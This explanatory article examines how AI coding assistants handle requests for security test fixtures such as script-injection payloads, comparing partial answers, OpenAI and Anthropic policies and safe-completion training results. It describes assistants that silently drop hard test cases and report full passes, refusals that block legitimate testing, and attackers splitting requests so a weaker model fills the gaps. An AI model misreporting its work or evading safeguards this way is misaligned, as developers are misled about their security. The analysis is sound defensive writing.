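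Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, and its current guide no longer lists it. The guide does document the format of a refusal, including a field that gives the category, such as "cyber". A developer can therefore save a sample refusal as a fixture and have her tests return it in place of a live answer. This checks her code without putting anything in the repository that could stop an agent, but it won't alert her if Anthropic later changes the format.

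## What can an assistant do besides complying or refusing?

An assistant that won't write a particular payload can still do most of the surrounding work. It can use strings from a public collection, write harmless payloads, build the tests but leave the payload blank, ask about the program, or direct the developer to a model with looser safeguards. If it leaves anything out, it has to tell the developer, because a test suite is easier to pass without its hardest cases.

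### Six responses and what they cost

| Response | Cost to the developer | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Use strings from a public collection | The tests cover only known attacks | Nothing new |
| Write inert payloads | The tests show that an attack runs, but not how much damage it could do | An attack that still needs a harmful part |
| Build everything except the riskiest payload | She has to find or write that payload herself | Test code and harmless inputs |
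| Ask a question | A short wait, or a long one if nobody is watching | A chance to invent an answer |
| Point to verified access | Identity checks and a wait of days | Nothing, unless they pass the checks |
| Decline and name what is missing | Part of the program stays untested | Some idea of where the limit is |

A harmless script can show that it ran by opening a small box containing the number 1, and a prompt injection fixture can contain an instruction for the model to end its reply with an agreed nonsense word. This also makes the test more exact, because it only has to check for the box or the word.

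An assistant can write the test code and leave the team to supply the attack payload. For a team that wants a hostile macro to test its mail scanner, the assistant can write the code that passes a document to the scanner and checks the verdict, along with documents containing ordinary macros that the scanner should allow. This saves the team most of the programming, but it only helps teams that already have malicious samples.

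Verified access takes the longest, so the assistant should finish whatever it can before suggesting it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have tiers for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two from August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and recommends starting with Blue for most defensive work. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for reproducing vulnerabilities in an authorized test environment and verifying repairs. Those tasks are very close to writing a regression test.

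### When a partial answer is best

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others can do so little damage that they are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions.

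Partial answers fit between these extremes. Suppose that 1,000 people send the same request and 10 of them are attackers. A full answer is worth 10 points to each defender, a partial answer is worth 7, and a refusal is worth nothing. The harm each attacker does depends on the payload. Subtracting the total harm from the total benefit gives these results:

| Payload | Harm per attacker (full answer / partial answer) | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
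|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook string | 5 / 0 | 9,850 | 6,930 | 0 |
| Moderately risky | 500 / 20 | 4,900 | 6,730 | 0 |
| Very dangerous | 50,000 / 1,000 | −490,100 | −3,070 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more generally. A partial answer beats a full one when

(1 − p) × (benefit lost per defender) < p × (harm avoided per attacker)

where p is the share of senders who are attackers. Here each defender loses 3 points, so the partial answer has to avoid at least 297 points of harm per attacker to be worthwhile. It can't do that for a textbook string. An assistant that gives the developer with the comment form a cautious overview of script injection, instead of the scripts, has made the same mistake as one that refuses, only more politely.

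### Training models to answer in part

OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers, which it calls safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why the company moved away from training models only to comply or refuse. They asked o3, an older model trained that way, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material in two wordings. It answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5, the first model trained on safe completions, withheld the figures even when the question sounded innocent. Like a test with an empty slot for the payload, its answer was a template of the circuit with symbols in place of numbers, which the user could fill in from the manufacturer's data.

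The training teaches the model to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives scores for its answers, each answer earns

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe partial answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Useful alternatives also count toward h, so the model gains by offering them even when it has to decline.

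To compare the two kinds of training, Yuan and colleagues trained a pair of otherwise matched models, one on refusals and one on safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways. People reviewed answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, some of them harmless, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy:

| | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
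|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusals) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The matched pair is better evidence because only the safety training differed. It suggests that partial answers can be much more helpful without being less safe.

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave results in the same direction, but its helpfulness scale favors safe completions. A bare refusal scores 1 out of 4, while a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3. Replacing refusals with alternatives will therefore raise the score even if users don't want the alternatives. The main results also combine cybersecurity with other illicit behavior, so they don't show how well the method works for security requests.

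*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for improving refusals. The method keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the wording toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

General guidance is often the least useful kind of partial answer to a request for test fixtures, because a developer can't test a filter with a description of how script injection works. To reduce a fixture's risk, an assistant should usually keep the technical detail and make the effect harmless, or leave out one payload and write the others properly.

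### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version has no rule about fixtures, but several of its general rules apply. OpenAI has revised the document since, including in August 2026, so details may have changed.

One OpenAI rule lets models translate, reformat, classify or encode material that the user supplies, even if they wouldn't be allowed to write it themselves, because a user who already has the text gains little from the transformation. A developer who pastes in a public collection of attack strings can therefore ask the model to turn it into a fixture file in her project's format. The model must not add new disallowed material or fill in missing parts, and the rule doesn't let it fetch the strings from a web address. It also can't encode disallowed text of its own to get around these limits, since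 OpenAI treats encoded text the same as the plain version. The exception probably isn't necessary for textbook scripts, but it could help a team with riskier samples.

When a user has a legitimate goal but asks for prohibited help, OpenAI tells the model to decline that help and suggest another way to reach the goal. In OpenAI's example, a person wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model should refuse the forgery and offer help with an appeal. Similarly, an assistant asked for a test fixture could decline to write a working attack on a commercial product and offer to test the developer's own configuration of that product.

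OpenAI is stricter about asking users their intent. If a request is ambiguous and nothing else rules it out, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. The model "should never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and there is no sign that anyone plans to build one, the model should do the arithmetic without asking about the user's plans. If the user says they want to build it, the model should refuse even the arithmetic.

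The model can ask about the task itself, such as what the user wants if that is unclear. It should confirm before taking an action that could have serious consequences or be hard to undo.

These rules are goals, and models don't always follow them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind it or have unintended effects. One reason OpenAI gives for writing detailed rules is that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what they will do with the answer, or what other safeguards exist.

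### One session from start to finish

Suppose the developer with the comment form starts again and has an agent write the filter as well as the tests.

She first asks for a sanitizer. Nothing in this request could help an attacker, but the agent needs to know whether comments should allow any formatting, such as bold text or links. It should ask her if she is there. Otherwise, it can remove all formatting, which is safer, and tell her about the assumption. It should also prefer an established library to new code, and name the library so that she knows whose updates to install.

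Next she asks for tests. The agent should write them in full, using standard attack scripts from a public collection, a few inert variations and some harmless look-alikes. It doesn't need to know why she wants them. Because the same agent wrote the filter, the public scripts are especially useful as an independent check. Before finishing, the agent should switch the filter off and check that the tests with attack scripts fail, then switch it back on and check that all the tests pass.

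A week later, a visitor reports that a comment made a box appear on the page, and she pastes the report into the session. The agent should reproduce the problem on a local copy, fix the filter and add the visitor's comment as a regression test. It should then write several inert variations of the comment that test the same flaw, because a fix that stops one comment may miss a slightly different one. These variations are riskier than the textbook strings but still reasonable, as long as the flaw is in her own code. If the flaw is in the library, the agent should suggest a private report to the maintainers and keep the variations out of any public repository until they release a fix.

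The visitor's report is also text from a stranger. If the visitor recommends turning off the filter for logged-in users, the agent shouldn't do it for that reason alone. OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions in quoted text and attached files as information, unless the user has given those instructions authority.

Finally, the developer asks the agent to post the same inputs to another recipe site's comment form, to see whether it has the same bug. The agent should decline. She may well mean to help, but the agent would be acting on somebody else's computer without the owner's permission. If the other site has the bug, the posted script could run in the browser of everyone who reads the page. Even a harmless script would show pop-up boxes to strangers, and the agent might be unable to delete the comment.

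OpenAI's rules for agents lead to the same decision. An agent must stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, which until now was the developer's own project. High-risk activities, including hacking, need explicit authorization. OpenAI doesn't say who can authorize what, but the sensible reading is that the developer can authorize tests of her own server and not of a stranger's.

The agent can still offer to run the inputs against her own staging server, or draft a note telling the other site's owner about the bug and the fix. It can also check whether the site runs a bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for flaws under published rules. Anthropic lets people with verified access do independent bug bounty research without the separate approval it requires for client work, but they must follow the program's rules and stay within their tier.

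If she replies that she owns the other site too, the agent needs better evidence than her word. Many commercial website scanners ask customers to prove they control a site by placing a particular file on it, which is easy for the owner but difficult for anyone else. An agent could ask for the same proof.

The refusal has limited effect. The developer can still paste the strings into the other form by hand, and she hardly needs the agent for that because most of them are public. The agent withholds only the automated attack, which matters more if she lists a thousand sites in her next request.

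The agent shouldn't delete the tests it has already written, because they still test her filter well. It also shouldn't report her, since OpenAI says its models must not act as enforcers of law or morality. But if she says she wants to break into the other site, the agent should stop helping with anything that would serve that purpose, including inputs it would otherwise have written. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent in all its verified tiers.

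### Tests that go missing

A developer whose request is refused outright at least knows that she doesn't have her tests. It is worse if the agent writes the easy cases, drops the difficult ones and reports that everything passes.

Suppose a developer asks for 20 hostile comments to test her filter, 12 of them textbook scripts and 8 harder variations. The filter stops all 12 scripts but only 2 of the variations, so the full suite gives a detection rate of 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the assistant leaves out the variations without telling her, the rate becomes 12 out of 12, or 100%. An assistant is most likely to withhold the attacks that work best, so silent omissions will usually make a program look safer than it is.

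Under OpenAI's honesty rules, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. If it can't follow an instruction, it should say so and then carry out the rest of the request. Anthropic's constitution likewise treats it as dishonest for Claude to deliver a watered-down result while implying that it did its best. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but it must make clear that it isn't helping fully.

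In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents seldom mentioned vulnerabilities in their own code unprompted, even though most could find them when asked. The experiment didn't cover missing tests, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on the agent's closing message to reveal them.

An agent that leaves out a payload should record the omission in the test suite as well as in its message. It can add a test named after the missing case that fails until somebody supplies the input. Most testing tools can also mark a test as skipped and show a reason, but a suite with skipped tests normally still passes, so people may overlook them. A failing test is harder to ignore, though it may also block a release. That is appropriate if the missing case covers a serious type of attack. For a minor one, a skipped test with a clear note should be enough.

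The note has to be specific without revealing what the agent withheld. OpenAI's rule for cases where local law requires a model to leave something out would work well here. The model states what type of information it removed and why, but not the content itself. For a fixture, the note might read "8 of 20 hostile comments missing: variations that get past the shared library." The developer then knows what she still has to test, and an attacker doesn't learn how to write the variations.

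She can also check the suite herself. Running it with the filter off will expose placeholders, but it won't reveal tests the agent left out, so she should also compare the suite with her own list of the attacks it should cover. Both checks take minutes, and a team can automate them.

### Leaks, rehearsed answers and absent users

Partial answers can still help attackers. In a matched comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. They suggest the additional failures were probably minor, and their other results support this. Human reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe from the safe-completion model than from the refusal-trained one, and half as many from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have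 led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

However, the graders judged each answer separately, so the study can't show what an attacker could assemble from several of them. When Trajectory Labs split up its requests to Fable 5.1, a weaker model supplied what was missing in four cases. A partial answer therefore protects people only if the missing part is hard to get elsewhere. Leaving a blank for a website's address achieves almost nothing because anyone can fill it in, but finding an input that gets past a widely used library takes skill, so leaving that out does more to protect people.

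An attacker can prepare for an assistant's questions. They can invent a claim of authorization as easily in reply to a question as in the original request, so an assistant loses little by following OpenAI's rule against asking about intent.

Questions are more useful to the assistant when the answers shape the fixture, such as which function the test should call, what the filter should allow, and whether the code relies on a library. If the user invents the answers, the assistant will write tests for a program that doesn't exist. But an attacker who has the target's code can answer truthfully, so the assistant still has to consider what the payload could do to other users of that code.

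An agent often has nobody to ask, because developers leave it to work overnight or start it automatically whenever the code changes. OpenAI wants the user and the agent to agree in advance on what the agent may do and when it has to stop for approval. OpenAI also warns against asking for too many confirmations, since people get used to approving everything.

A team can put rules for fixtures in the agent's standing instructions. The rules might allow public strings and inert variations, forbid test traffic to any outside address, and require a failing test for every payload the agent omits. If the instructions don't cover a case, the agent can finish the other tests and leave the question for the developer to answer in the morning. Omitting a payload delays the developer by one night, since the agent can add it the next day. If the question is whether the agent may send something to another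 company's server, it should treat the lack of an answer as a no, because it can't undo an attack.
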